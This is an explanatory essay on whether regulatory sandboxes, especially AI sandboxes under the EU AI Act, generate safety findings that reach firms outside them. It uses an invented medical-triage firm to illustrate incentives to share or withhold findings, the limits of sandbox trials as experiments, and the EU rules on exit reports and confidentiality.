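# Do regulatory sandboxes produce safety knowledge that others can use?

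## What a regulatory sandbox is and what it would mean for its lessons to spread

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a regulator supervises or advises selected firms while they develop or test a new product, such as a payment app, a drone or a program that reads medical scans, before it goes on general sale. The word comes from computing, where programmers run untested code in an isolated "sandbox" so that a fault cannot damage the live system.

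Few firms get into a sandbox. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, accepted 13% of applicants to its sandbox in 2025, according to its *Innovation Insights*. Participants, the firms and public bodies that a sandbox admits, get expert attention that their competitors do not, often at public expense. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) puts the state budget for Norway's AI sandbox at 3 million kroner in 2020 and 9.2 million in 2022.

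The usual defence of that expense is that everyone else learns something too. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which runs the scheme, offers its advice free "in exchange for full openness about the assessments that are made", and draws on the projects when it writes guidelines for other organisations. For safety, this defence holds only if the sandbox both produces knowledge about how products cause harm and gets that knowledge used by non-participants, the firms and public bodies outside the scheme.

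The regulatory sandbox came out of British financial policy. In March 2015, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's *FinTech Futures* proposed adapting the clinical trial to finance. Firms would pilot new services on real customers under an agreed protocol, with ethical approval, a provisional licence and close oversight. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) turned the proposal into a plan that November, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) dates the first call for applications to June 2016. The plan listed four benefits: a quicker route to market, easier access to finance, more products tested, and a chance for the regulator to build in consumer protection. It did not list learning by firms outside the sandbox as a benefit. Genicot's *From Blueprint to Reality* (2024) recounts how other countries copied the model in finance and how regulators of energy,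 transport, health and data protection adopted it too. *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a survey by the think tank Datasphere Initiative, lists 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology as of January 2025, including some still in preparation; 31 of the 66 are national schemes for AI. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the EU's 2024 AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one.

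### From application to exit

Tarnside is an invented firm with nine employees and one product. Patients of a family doctor's surgery type their symptoms into a form, and Tarnside's AI model sorts each message into one of three queues: call back within the hour, see today, or book a routine appointment. Clinicians call this sorting triage. Rating a message too urgent wastes a doctor's time, but rating it not urgent enough can leave someone with a heart attack waiting for a routine appointment.

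When Tarnside applies, it has to explain what is new about the tool, who benefits, why it needs a regulator's help and how it would run a test. Timetables differ between regulators. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff screen an application in two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials then takes eight to twelve weeks to consider those that pass. Firms that fail the screening get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal.

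Once admitted, Tarnside gets a case officer, and the firm and the regulator write a plan. The plan sets out what the firm will test, on whom and for how long, what it will measure, and what would make it stop. At the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, firms have up to a month to complete the plan. The ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions* also require an exit plan, so that the firm can shut the trial down at any point with as little harm as possible to the people whose data it uses.

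The UK's medicines and devices regulator (the MHRA) has run the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, since 2024. The Datasphere Initiative's online profile *MHRA* lists three kinds of test used there: workshops in which experts talk through a scenario, virtual tests on real or synthetic data, and tests in real-world settings. Suppose Tarnside does all three. Doctors and regulators spend a day discussing how the tool could go wrong. The firm then runs its model on 2,000 old messages that doctors have already graded, deliberately chosen to include many emergencies. Finally, two surgeries use the tool for six months, the normal length of an FCA test, and a nurse checks every ranking before anyone acts on it. The firm changes the model twice along the way.

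At the end, an exit report sets out what the firm did, found and learned. The FCA gives the firm three months to write it, while ICO staff write the report themselves and show the firm a draft. Tarnside can then launch the tool, redesign it or drop it.

### Three kinds of scheme with one name

Tarnside's sandbox put a product in front of patients, which many sandboxes never do. The Datasphere Initiative acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how to classify sandboxes, but the difference that matters for safety is what happens to the product.

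In live testing, the original form of sandbox, firms supply the product to a limited number of real customers while the regulator relaxes some of its rules. Firms still need authorisation for any regulated activity, as the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page warns. Most start-ups get a restricted authorisation, with lighter entry requirements and a cap on how much business they may do. The FCA can also waive a rule for a single firm, or promise in a letter to take no enforcement action over the test. Live testing is the form of sandbox most likely to reveal harms that nobody predicted, because real people use the product in ways its designers did not expect.

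A sandbox test can miss problems, and the FCA gave two reasons before its sandbox began: customers who know they are in a test behave differently, and cautious customers decline to join. Safeguards also hide problems. The FCA reports that in some early tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser reviewed the software's recommendations. Tarnside's nurse does the same job. This makes patients safer, but the trial then measures the tool and the nurse together, so a surgery that later drops the nurse is using the tool in a way nobody has tested. Firms may also be testing for something other than harm; many of the FCA's first participants wanted to know whether customers would buy.

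The number of cases also limits what a trial can show. If a tool handles *n* independent cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose the two surgeries receive 600 urgent messages in six months and the model misplaces none. Its true error rate could still be one in 200. At that rate, a national service receiving a thousand urgent messages a day would misplace five a day on average.

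In an advisory sandbox, by contrast, the regulator's lawyers and technologists discuss a product that is still in development, and all the ordinary rules stay in force. European data protection authorities run sandboxes this way because European data protection law does not let them grant exemptions. The participant learns what the law requires of its design, and the discussion covers harm only as far as that law does. Tarnside might discover that its form collects health details it does not need and delete the question, which would improve privacy by reasoning alone, without a trial. But the discussion may never address whether the model misses heart attacks. The ICO tells participants that its feedback is not a full audit and will not identify every risk, and Norwegian officials told Paul and Åm that their sandbox "is not a compliance check".

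A rehearsal sandbox lets firms practise complying with a law that does not yet bind them. They draft the risk assessment and technical file that the law will require, and the authority learns which requirements are unclear or unworkable. This can also produce safety knowledge as a by-product, because a firm that must document its error rate has to measure it first. However, a complete file proves only that the firm has a procedure for handling risk, not that the risk is low.

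The boundaries are loose in practice. The AI Act's definition of a sandbox covers development, training, validation and testing, with real-world tests "where appropriate", so a national authority could build any of the three or a mixture. Three European schemes for AI show the range:

- Spain created its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023 to rehearse compliance, as the government presentation *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas para una inteligencia artificial* (2025) explains, and in 2025 began hosting 12 high-risk AI systems, the class on which the AI Act places its strictest requirements short of a ban.
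- Norway's data protection authority has run an advisory sandbox since 2021, with projects that normally last three to six months.
- The UK's AI Airlock examines medical devices that use AI, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page announces a third phase, which the regulator launched in October 2026.

### Safety knowledge and legal-interpretation knowledge

Suppose Tarnside comes out of its sandbox with two findings, both as fictional as the firm.

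Older people who have a heart attack sometimes write about tiredness or an upset stomach and do not mention chest pain. The old messages included 60 of this kind from patients over 75, and the model put 9 of them in the routine queue. After Tarnside made the model treat sudden tiredness in that age group as urgent, the model misplaced 2 of the 60 but raised more false alarms. These findings are safety knowledge, which means knowledge of how a product can cause harm, how often, under what conditions, and which measures reduce that harm.

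The regulator also advised Tarnside that its tool counts as a medical device because it ranks patients by urgency, and that the firm must report each retraining of the model as a change to that device. This is legal-interpretation knowledge, which concerns what a rule requires of a kind of product, not whether the product is safe.

A competitor could follow the legal advice, registering its device and reporting every retraining, and still send elderly heart patients to the back of the queue. If it knew only the medical finding, it could build a safer tool that broke the law. The two kinds of knowledge also carry over to other firms differently. The legal advice applies at once to every product of the same type, until the law or the regulator's view changes. The medical finding comes from one model and one collection of messages, and Tarnside checked its remedy on the same 60 messages that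 had exposed the fault. The finding's external validity, the degree to which it holds for other products, sites or groups, is unknown until someone tests it elsewhere.

Knowledge about the law and knowledge about safety overlap when a rule is itself about safety. If a law demands "appropriate" accuracy, a regulator cannot say what is appropriate without facts about error rates. Even so, a long and helpful exit report about legal duties may contain nothing on how often the product fails.

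### Six steps from a finding to its use elsewhere

Transfer happens when people who did not take part in a sandbox use knowledge it produced. For this to happen, people have to produce the knowledge, record it, publish it, generalise it, receive it and use it. Tarnside's heart finding could get lost at any step.

A sandbox doesn't produce safety knowledge when nobody looks for it. If the old messages had included few patients over 75, the weakness would have stayed hidden. The nurse in the live trial might also have corrected the rankings without recording how often. An advisory sandbox would probably not have found the problem.

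Solved problems tend to be lost at the recording stage. By the time someone writes the exit report, the model works reasonably well, so the writer naturally describes that version. The earlier failure, which another developer most needs to know about, may remain only in an engineer's notes and the case officer's memory.

Publication comes next, under confidentiality rules that vary by scheme. Tarnside has investors and would prefer not to be publicly associated with heart attacks. A published statement that the firm refined its model after clinical feedback would be accurate but useless to others.

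Generalising means turning a fact about one product into a statement about a class of products. To do that, someone has to work out why the model failed. If it learned mostly from the records of younger patients, for example, other tools with similar training data might fail in the same way, and the regulator could add a specific check to its guidance. Guidance is a general and usually non-binding statement of how to meet a rule. With only one case to go on, the regulator may prudently say nothing, or it may give advice so broad ("test on a representative population") that every developer believes it already complies.

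A developer abroad may never hear of the guidance, and neither may a hospital that buys triage software but does not think of itself as a regulated body. Even those who receive the guidance may not use it. A rival firm may read about the problem and carry on because it has no archive of old messages to test against, thinks its own model is different, or sees no penalty for ignoring the advice. The MHRA states that its Airlock reports are not formal guidance, so manufacturers have no duty to follow them.

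A scheme could do fairly well at each of the six steps and still lose most of what it found. If four in five findings survived each step, about a quarter would reach use (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). If half survived each step, fewer than 2% would. Nobody has measured the real rates, and the steps are not independent.

A regulator can also apply what it learns in a sandbox to other firms without sharing any documents. The case officer who watched Tarnside's model fail can ask the next triage firm how its tool handles older patients, which may protect that firm's patients even if the firm has never heard of Tarnside. This is regulatory learning, meaning what the regulator itself learns from a sandbox and can use in guidance, supervision or law. A thin public record is therefore weak evidence that no lessons spread, though it makes any spread much harder to check.

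Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Exit reports and technical test results show what a sandbox produced, recorded and published. Comparing them with later guidance and legislation can show what the regulator generalised. The direct evidence of reception and use is what people outside the sandbox say in interviews and surveys. Statistical studies can detect a spillover, meaning an effect on firms outside the sandbox, but a change in those firms' behaviour does not show which piece of knowledge caused it. Economic theory and legal texts show who has a reason to share knowledge and who is allowed to, which helps predict where it will stop spreading.

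## Theory: why firms and regulators might share findings or keep them

Tarnside's heart finding would help every other developer of triage software, but Tarnside has little reason to share it. Economists' standard explanation starts with how knowledge differs from ordinary goods.

Any number of firms can use a finding at once. Tarnside now knows that its model misses heart attacks in older patients who write only about tiredness. A rival that learns of this can check for the same fault without repeating the work that led to the discovery, and each additional rival can do so with no more effort than the first. From the public's point of view, everyone who could use the finding should have it.

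The firm that made a finding bears the risk of sharing it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) describes two fears that may keep developers away from regulators: that they may have to show algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors, and that the officials may not like what they see. Publication also exposes the finding to customers, investors and lawyers. Under the AI Act, a participant that follows its sandbox plan in good faith is exempt from the Act's fines but remains liable for harm to third parties, so a published failure could also be used in a lawsuit.

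Tarnside also cannot charge the people who benefit. It might patent a clever remedy, but hospitals don't pay royalties for learning that someone else's model failed. A firm that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore disclose too little, even when others would gain far more from the finding than the firm would lose by disclosing it.

Some firms do have reasons to share what they learn. If hospitals read that one triage tool missed heart attacks, they may stop buying any triage software, so a market leader has a motive to warn its rivals, though a firm with nine employees has less of one. Firms can also use good results as advertising. The CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note that collects the views of academics, officials and practitioners, includes the suggestion that firms can gain a competitive advantage by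 presenting their compliance well. But this motive favours good results, so if firms choose what to publish, outsiders will mostly read about the tests that went well.

How much disclosure harms a firm also depends on the kind of knowledge. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Done right, regulatory sandboxes can promote competition*, argues that when regulators in effect act as a firm's lawyers, they should share the resulting legal insights with the public, and that they can do so without revealing proprietary information. That seems right for most legal advice. A regulator can announce that software which ranks patients by urgency is a medical device without revealing anything about Tarnside. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on learning under the AI Act, suggests that exit reports could similarly make the interpretation reached in one case reusable in others. Safety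 findings are harder to separate from the firm, because they describe what was wrong with its product. The theory therefore predicts that firms and regulators will share legal interpretations more readily than safety findings.

### Why compulsory publication can empty a sandbox

Firms choose whether to join a sandbox. If a regulator requires every participant to publish everything, firms will stay away when they expect publication to harm them more than the regulator's advice helps them. *The Sandbox Paradox*, a law review article on financial sandboxes, describes a related problem. A sandbox has to offer participants some relief in order to work, but that relief gives them an advantage over similar firms outside. Publishing the lessons would shrink that advantage and give firms less reason to apply.

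AI sandboxes in the EU offer firms less than financial ones do. As Ahern explains, they cannot generally relax the law for participants, and they do not give a firm a presumption of conformity, meaning a legal assumption that its product meets the AI Act. The firm gets an exit report that the bodies checking its product must take "positively into account". It can also get help outside the sandbox by asking a central help desk, following technical standards that do carry the presumption once they are ready, hiring a private testing company, or running its own trial under the Act's conditions. The better these alternatives are, the less publicity a firm will accept in return for a place in the sandbox.

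We do not know how close firms are to that limit. Contributors to the CybeRights Center's note worry that organisations stay out because the time, money and exposure outweigh the benefits, and they point out that there is hardly any robust economic analysis of those benefits. The numbers below are therefore invented, and only their relative size matters.

Suppose the regulator's advice is worth €50,000 to Tarnside, and taking part costs €30,000 in staff time. If nobody publishes anything, Tarnside gains €20,000. A full report on its failures would cost it another €30,000 in lost customers and help to rivals, leaving it €10,000 worse off than if it had never applied. A redacted report, without the firm's name or the details of its model, would cost it €10,000, leaving it €10,000 better off. Other developers, hospitals and patients would gain €400,000 from the full findings and €250,000 from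 the redacted ones.

| Publication rule | Tarnside's gain from joining | Does it join? | Gain to others | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | +20 | Yes | 0 | 20 |
| Redacted report | +10 | Yes | 250 | 260 |
| Full report | −10 | No | 0 | 0 |

The redacted report is the best of these rules because Tarnside would refuse full publication, and the regulator would then get none of the findings, which are worth 400. A payment of slightly more than 10 would persuade Tarnside to accept full publication, which would produce a total of 390.

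In the example, the case for public funding also depends largely on outsiders, who receive 250 of the 260 in benefits from the sandbox with redacted reports. If the regulator spends 100 on each participant, that sandbox has a net gain of 160, while the secret one has a net loss of 80.

The best rule depends on these numbers. Tarnside would accept full publication if it cost the firm less than 20, or if the advice were worth more than 60. Advice could well be worth that much to a firm that cannot sell anything without a regulator's approval. If even a redacted report cost Tarnside more than 20, it would join only if promised secrecy.

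Secrecy would also be better if redaction removed nearly everything useful, since a redacted report has to be worth at least 10 to others to justify the firm's loss from sharing it. "The model put 9 of 60 unusual heart cases in the routine queue" would probably be worth that much, and it names nobody, whereas "The developer refined its model after clinical feedback" probably would not. If the sandbox has only one triage firm, though, leaving out the name does very little to hide which firm it is.

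With many firms, the better choice depends on how many would leave if reports were published in full. If ten firms would all accept redaction, and each had findings as valuable as Tarnside's, their redacted reports would be worth 2,500 to outsiders. Full reports would be worth more if seven firms stayed (2,800) but less if only six did (2,400). This comparison probably overstates the value of full publication, because firms that expect embarrassing results have the most reason to leave, and their findings may be the ones that others most need.

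### The regulator's own reasons for silence

So far this argument has assumed that the regulator wants only what is best for the public. Crampes and Estache (2023), in *Efficiency vs. equity concerns in regulatory sandboxes*, point out that economic models often begin with a regulator who is benevolent, all-powerful and all-knowing, "roughly the attributes of a 'God'". They note that real regulators have limited powers, incomplete information and sometimes private agendas.

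Regulators may keep findings to themselves partly because general statements are hard to take back. A regulator advising Tarnside considers one product and one set of facts, but firms with products its staff never imagined will rely on the wording of published guidance. Ahern notes that a sandbox authority's reading of the AI Act could conflict with that of an authority in another member state, or with the technical standards still in preparation, which will have close to legal force. A cautious official may prefer to wait, because firms will complain about guidance that is wrong, while patients whom earlier guidance would have saved are hard to identify.

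Regulators are also short of staff time. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, cites interviews from 2019 in which almost two thirds of regulators said they had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. Most of that effort goes into working with participants individually. Turning a case into general advice is extra work that begins after the firm has left, when the next group of firms needs the same staff. Guidance can save time later if it answers a question that many firms would otherwise ask one by one, which is more likely with a common legal question than with an unusual fault in a model.

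Regulators also want their sandboxes to succeed. Allen, a law professor and long-standing critic of financial sandboxes, argues that a regulator that has selected and nurtured a firm can become its "cheerleader", and may then be reluctant to share information with regulators supervising rival firms elsewhere. Officials who learn about a technology mainly from the firms that sell it may also come to see it as those firms do. These are arguments from incentives, but Allen also cites one study of how regulators behaved. Douglas Sarro found that Canadian securities regulators, when they used sandboxes for crypto trading platforms, tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from the securities business, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to attract public attention. His study covers one industry in one country, but it gives some reason to doubt that close contact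 with firms will by itself reveal new dangers.

A sandbox that reports no failures is probably under-reporting them, according to the CybeRights Center's note. One contributor also proposes that regulators agree beforehand never to use failed cases as an argument for weaker rules. This would remove a firm's incentive to exaggerate how hard a rule is to follow, but it would also make it harder to act on an honest finding that a rule does not work.

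### Is a sandbox an experiment?

Even if a regulator and a firm both wanted to share everything, they would still have to work out what their findings prove. Supporters of sandboxes often use the language of science, and the idea began as an adaptation of the clinical trial. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines sandboxes as "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time" (quoted by Ahern). Its *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* describes their purpose as understanding an innovation's opportunities and risks and developing suitable rules for it. *MARLA* (2026), a proposed framework for "evidence-based regulatory learning", points out that the AI Act lists such learning among the objectives of its sandboxes. On this view, lawmakers can watch how a technology behaves on a small scale before they write or revise a rule, instead of guessing.

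One contributor to the CybeRights Center's note rejects the comparison outright, arguing that a sandbox typically has no research question, no hypothesis and no method that could guarantee reproducible results. The note also records the objection that "evidence" implies a standard of proof that sandboxes cannot meet, and that "outcomes" would be more accurate.

Ranchordás (2021) makes the methodological criticism most fully in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*. Ranchordás, a professor of public law, distinguishes sandboxes from experimental regulations, in which a legislature applies a different rule to part of the population for a limited time to see what happens. Ranchordás sees sandboxes mainly as a way of enforcing the law differently for a few chosen firms.

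Even proper legal experiments often go wrong. Ranchordás reports that in 2019 France's Council of State, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, reviewed two decades of such experiments and found that most had methodological defects, such as contradictory objectives and badly constructed samples. In some cases the authorities extended a measure to everyone before the trial had ended, or used the trial to support a decision they had already made. The review did not focus on sandboxes, but regulators who run them face the same temptations and have fewer participants.

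Ranchordás sees the weakness as legal as well as scientific. A sandbox treats some firms better than their competitors, which is usually justified by what society learns in return. If the sandbox is too poorly designed to teach anyone anything, that justification fails. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025) otherwise favour sandboxes, but in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem* they find it troubling that governments so readily treat people's relationships and livelihoods as material for experiments.

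Ranchordás does not expect sandboxes to match clinical trials, and supporters need not claim that they do. Much of the disagreement between the two sides disappears once one asks what a particular finding is supposed to show. A single case can prove that a failure is possible. Tarnside's 9 misplaced messages show that a triage model can miss heart attacks in older people, which gives another developer good reason to look for the fault without waiting for a controlled trial. Legal advice does not need an experiment either. But claims about how often a product fails, or whether a remedy works, need an experiment or something close to it. A regulator would also want to rely on these claims when setting a threshold for a whole industry.

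### What a result needs before it can travel

Ranchordás borrows conditions from field experiments in social science. They concern who takes part, what the results are compared with, what people measure and whether anyone repeats the test.

Participants should resemble the firms and products that the lesson is meant for, which is hard to achieve when firms volunteer. Allen notes that regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law and so had no need to join, or about firms that claim the law does not apply to them. Selection narrows the group further. Spain chose its 12 systems from 44 applications, according to Ahern, with the degree of innovation or technical complexity counting for 20% of the score. Officials aimed for a wide range of systems, including a credit-rating tool, a facial recognition system and software that checks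 job applicants against a vacancy. This variety helps a regulator discover many kinds of problem, but the regulator can't learn much about recruitment tools in general from a single example.

A trial has internal validity if it can separate the effect of the product from everything else that happened during the trial, which requires a comparison. Ranchordás gives the example of raising the weekend speed limit on some motorways and comparing their traffic and air quality with those of motorways that keep the old limit. When the Netherlands introduced free pricing in dental care as an "experiment" in 2012, it did so across the whole country, so no region kept the old system for comparison. Political pressure ended the trial early. If dangerous delays fall by a third while two surgeries use Tarnside's tool, the cause could be the tool, a new receptionist or the end of the flu season. Observing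 similar surgeries without the tool over the same months would help to identify the cause. Ranchordás thinks that assigning participants to the two groups at random is difficult in such settings but not impossible.

The measurements should be settled before the trial starts. They should test a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the model sends fewer than 2% of urgent messages to the routine queue", rather than "the tool supports safe triage". The French Council of State recommended planning the data collection before launch, in a uniform format, and ideally gathering similar data from a comparable group outside the experiment. The CybeRights Center's note suggests recording how often human supervisors overrule a system, which would capture the corrections that Tarnside's nurse makes.

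A regulator learns little from a trial without incidents unless someone planned measurements that could have detected them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a regulator that learns about a technology's safety while a developer works on it. Under many simple policies, such as a flat tax on research, the worst case for the regulator starts with a period in which nobody learns anything. After that, only bad news can arrive, and its absence keeps the developer just optimistic enough to continue. The best policy in the model is a hard limit on the amount of activity, which the regulator adjusts as it becomes more or less confident about safety. This limit can be read as the boundary of a sandbox.

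Finally, someone has to repeat the test elsewhere. The model got 15% of Tarnside's 60 unusual heart messages wrong. If those 60 are a random sample of such messages in Tarnside's archive, the 95% confidence interval for the model's error rate runs from about 8% to 26%. Collecting more messages from the same archive would narrow that range, but it would not show how another model performs or how well this one handles messages in another language.

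Crampes and Estache stress that a sandbox shows an innovation's likely effect only in the sample it tests. They describe a British trial in which two electricity network companies tried a new way of pricing connections for on-street car chargers in Cambridge, Norwich and Redbridge. Drivers in another country might respond the same way, but the environmental benefit could disappear if that country generated the extra electricity from dirtier fuels.

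Trials in several countries would provide some of this repetition, but they have proved hard to arrange. Allen recounts how the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited firms in 2020 to test products in more than one jurisdiction. Of 38 applicants, 9 passed the assessment and 2 reached live testing, and there has been no second round. Where trials cannot be repeated, researchers can at least state how widely their results apply. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (2026), which describes a technical test environment built in Finland rather than a regulator's scheme, states that its findings come from one national network of companies and universities and should be applied elsewhere with caution.

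Each of these conditions makes findings more valuable to outsiders, but most of them cost the participant something. In the invented example, Tarnside gains only 10 from joining under the redacted rule. If the regulator also asked it to recruit comparison surgeries at a cost of 15, joining this better experiment would leave the firm 5 worse off, so it would stay out.

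## Legal rules on who may see sandbox findings

The law behind Tarnside's sandbox determines how much publicity the firm has to accept. Under the EU's AI Act, Tarnside could keep its exit report from the public, and even from the European Commission, by not agreeing to share it. The authority running the sandbox has to publish an annual report whether or not the firm agrees, but it has a lot of freedom over what to include.

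The EU has not changed the AI Act's rules on who may see a firm's sandbox results since it adopted them in 2024. It amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. It gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to get a national sandbox running, and changed the rules on sandbox plans, cooperation between authorities and the role of data protection regulators. It did not change the paragraphs of Article 57 on exit reports, publication and annual reports, or any of Article 78, which covers confidentiality.

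### What Article 57 requires and what it permits

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* carries the article as amended. Under paragraph 7, a firm can leave the sandbox with two documents, both from the authority. One is a written proof of the activities it carried out successfully, which the authority provides only if the firm asks. The other is the exit report, which the authority must always provide, and which covers the activities, the results and the "learning outcomes".

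Tarnside can use both documents as evidence when other bodies check whether its product meets the Act, so it has a commercial interest in what its exit report says. If an official records that the model misplaced 9 of 60 unusual heart messages, other developers could learn from this finding, but it also goes into the file that Tarnside will use to get its product approved.

Under paragraph 8, the Commission and the AI Board, a group of national representatives who coordinate how countries apply the Act, may read the exit report only if the firm agrees. The public may read it only if both the firm and the authority "explicitly agree". Either can refuse without giving a reason, and silence does not count as consent. Even if both agree, the Act permits publication but does not require it.

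The Act does not require a firm to decide on publication before it knows its results, so the firm can agree to publish only favorable reports. Article 57 does not mention redacted reports, though a firm and an authority could presumably agree to publish one.

Authorities must sometimes share information without the firm's consent. Paragraph 11 requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during testing. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the firm's participation, and it must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act. The AI Office would probably not learn of Tarnside's fault this way, because the firm found a partial remedy. The Act provides no alert for dangers that a participant has fixed but its competitors may still have.

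The annual report is the only account of results that Article 57 requires an authority to publish. The authority sends one to the AI Office and the Board each year, starting a year after the sandbox opens, and a final report when it closes. The reports must include best practices, incidents, lessons learnt and recommendations, which may include revising the Act. The authority must publish either the reports or "abstracts" of them online.

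Without naming Tarnside, an authority could warn in its annual report that a triage model had missed heart attacks in older people who did not mention chest pain. It could instead send that warning to Brussels and publish a short abstract on the number of applicants and their sectors. Paragraph 16 seems to allow either.

These reports may also come too late to help developers prepare for the Act's main requirements. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, its first annual report is due in August 2028 at the earliest. By then, the requirements will have applied for eight months to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Countries that open sandboxes earlier could publish sooner.

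Paragraph 17 requires the Commission to build a single website for information about the sandboxes, where firms can also ask authorities questions and request non-binding guidance. In its 2025 proposal for the amendment, the Commission described the website of its AI Act Service Desk as a "single information platform" for the whole Act. A shared site would help a Portuguese developer find a Polish exit report if the Polish firm had agreed to publish it. Germany's Federal Network Agency goes further than the law when it tells firms that the learning outcomes from sandboxes "are made available to all AI innovators".

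### What confidentiality protects

Some restrictions remain even after an agreement to publish. Under Article 78, everyone involved in applying the Act, including the Commission, national authorities and the private bodies that certify products, must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's explanatory *Recital 167*, on the European Commission's website, gives the reason as "trustful and constructive cooperation". This is close to the economic argument that firms will stay away from a regulator that exposes them.

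Source code is easier to classify as a trade secret than an error rate is. EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Tarnside could argue that its figure of 9 misplaced messages qualifies, since rivals would use the figure against it. The authority could answer that a weakness likely to affect many triage models is not one firm's secret. Article 78 does not settle the argument. It has applied only since August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

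Article 78 also requires an authority to delete the data it has collected as soon as it no longer needs them for the original purpose (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). Patients would want their messages deleted, but the 60 heart messages would also make a good test for the next triage tool. Unless the authority had planned for that use from the start, it might have to delete its copy.

Under paragraph 4 of the article, however, confidentiality does not limit the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. An authority that believed other triage tools were endangering patients might therefore be able to warn hospitals even if Tarnside objected. The paragraph adds no new duty to look for such cases.

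### The draft implementing regulation

Article 58 instructs the Commission to write common rules for all the sandboxes in an implementing regulation, which a committee of member states votes on. The rules must cover sandbox plans, exit reports and the terms on which firms take part. The 2026 amendment added governance to this list, including the role of data protection authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*).

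Article 58 has no rule of its own on publication, but some of its aims reach beyond the participants. The version in the European Commission's *Article 58*, which predates the amendment, requires the common rules to ensure that sandboxes help develop tools for testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and make it easier for researchers, certification bodies and standards organisations to get involved. A standards expert who watched Tarnside's tests could press for a check on older patients in a technical standard, even if nobody published the exit report. There is still time for this, because only one of the Act's harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

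In December 2025 the Commission released a draft of the common rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), for public comment. The draft would affect what outsiders learn, starting with the selection of applicants, when authorities would have to consider the potential for regulatory learning and how widely the lessons could apply. They would also have to keep secure records of what happens in each project.

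The draft is more specific than the Act about the exit report, which the authority would have to deliver within two months. The report would describe the main regulatory issues and how participants resolved them, including any good practices, tools, benchmarks or measures that others could replicate. It would also list serious incidents and lessons that apply to similar cases.

This list covers legal-interpretation knowledge better than safety knowledge. It omits error rates, the number and type of test cases, and failures that the firm later corrected. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is roughly one that causes death, serious harm to a person, or comparable damage to property, the environment, vital infrastructure or fundamental rights. Tarnside's model failed on old messages and hurt nobody, so the failure would not count. The authority could still report it among the "results" that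 Article 57 requires, or as background to the remedy, but the draft would not specifically require it to.

On publication, the draft goes further than the Act in four places:

| Information | AI Act, as amended | Draft implementing regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full exit report | The authority may publish it if it and the firm both agree | The authority must publish it if the firm agrees |
| Key findings from the exit report | No specific rule | The authority may publish non-confidential findings |
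| Testing tools and benchmarks from the sandbox | Sandboxes should help to develop them | The authority must publish those of proven relevance to compliance, if this infringes no intellectual property rights |
| Annual report | The authority must publish the report or an abstract | The authority must publish the report |

The rule on key findings could matter most for Tarnside. When the firm and the authority draw up the sandbox plan, the firm has to identify, as best it can, which information in the plan might be confidential. Under the draft, the authority is presumed to be able to disclose anything the plan doesn't mark as confidential. Because a firm writes its plan before it runs its tests, Tarnside could mark its source code and customer list, but not a weakness it had yet to discover. It could later ask to change the plan, but the authority could refuse.

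This presumption would give outsiders a narrow route to safety findings that firms did not want to publish. The authority could still choose to publish nothing. Article 78 would still protect real business secrets, even if the plan left them out, because the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to override the Act. For the same reason, the Commission probably cannot remove the authority's right, stated plainly in Article 57, to refuse publication of a full exit report.

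In its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* of 6 March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, asked the Commission to clarify how the two rules on exit reports fit together, including whether an authority may publish key findings only when the firm has refused to publish the full report. It did not oppose publication. It also noted that the draft requires annual reports where the Act accepts abstracts, and asked for the text to confirm that authorities must notify the AI Office of both temporary and permanent suspensions of tests.

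The draft provides for sandboxes devoted to one sector, and the EDPS also suggested adding sandboxes devoted to one technology. It reasoned that a lesson about why language models invent facts or show bias applies in many sectors, whereas a sandbox limited to one sector may show how a risk appears but miss its cause.

The Commission had not adopted the regulation by 1 April 2026, according to Marcelin, and it appears not to have done so by early December 2026. The December 2025 draft needs revision because it still gives August 2026 as the deadline for national sandboxes and predates the addition of governance to the list of subjects. Until the Commission adopts a final version, the duties in the right-hand column of the table are not binding.

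### A sandbox at EU level

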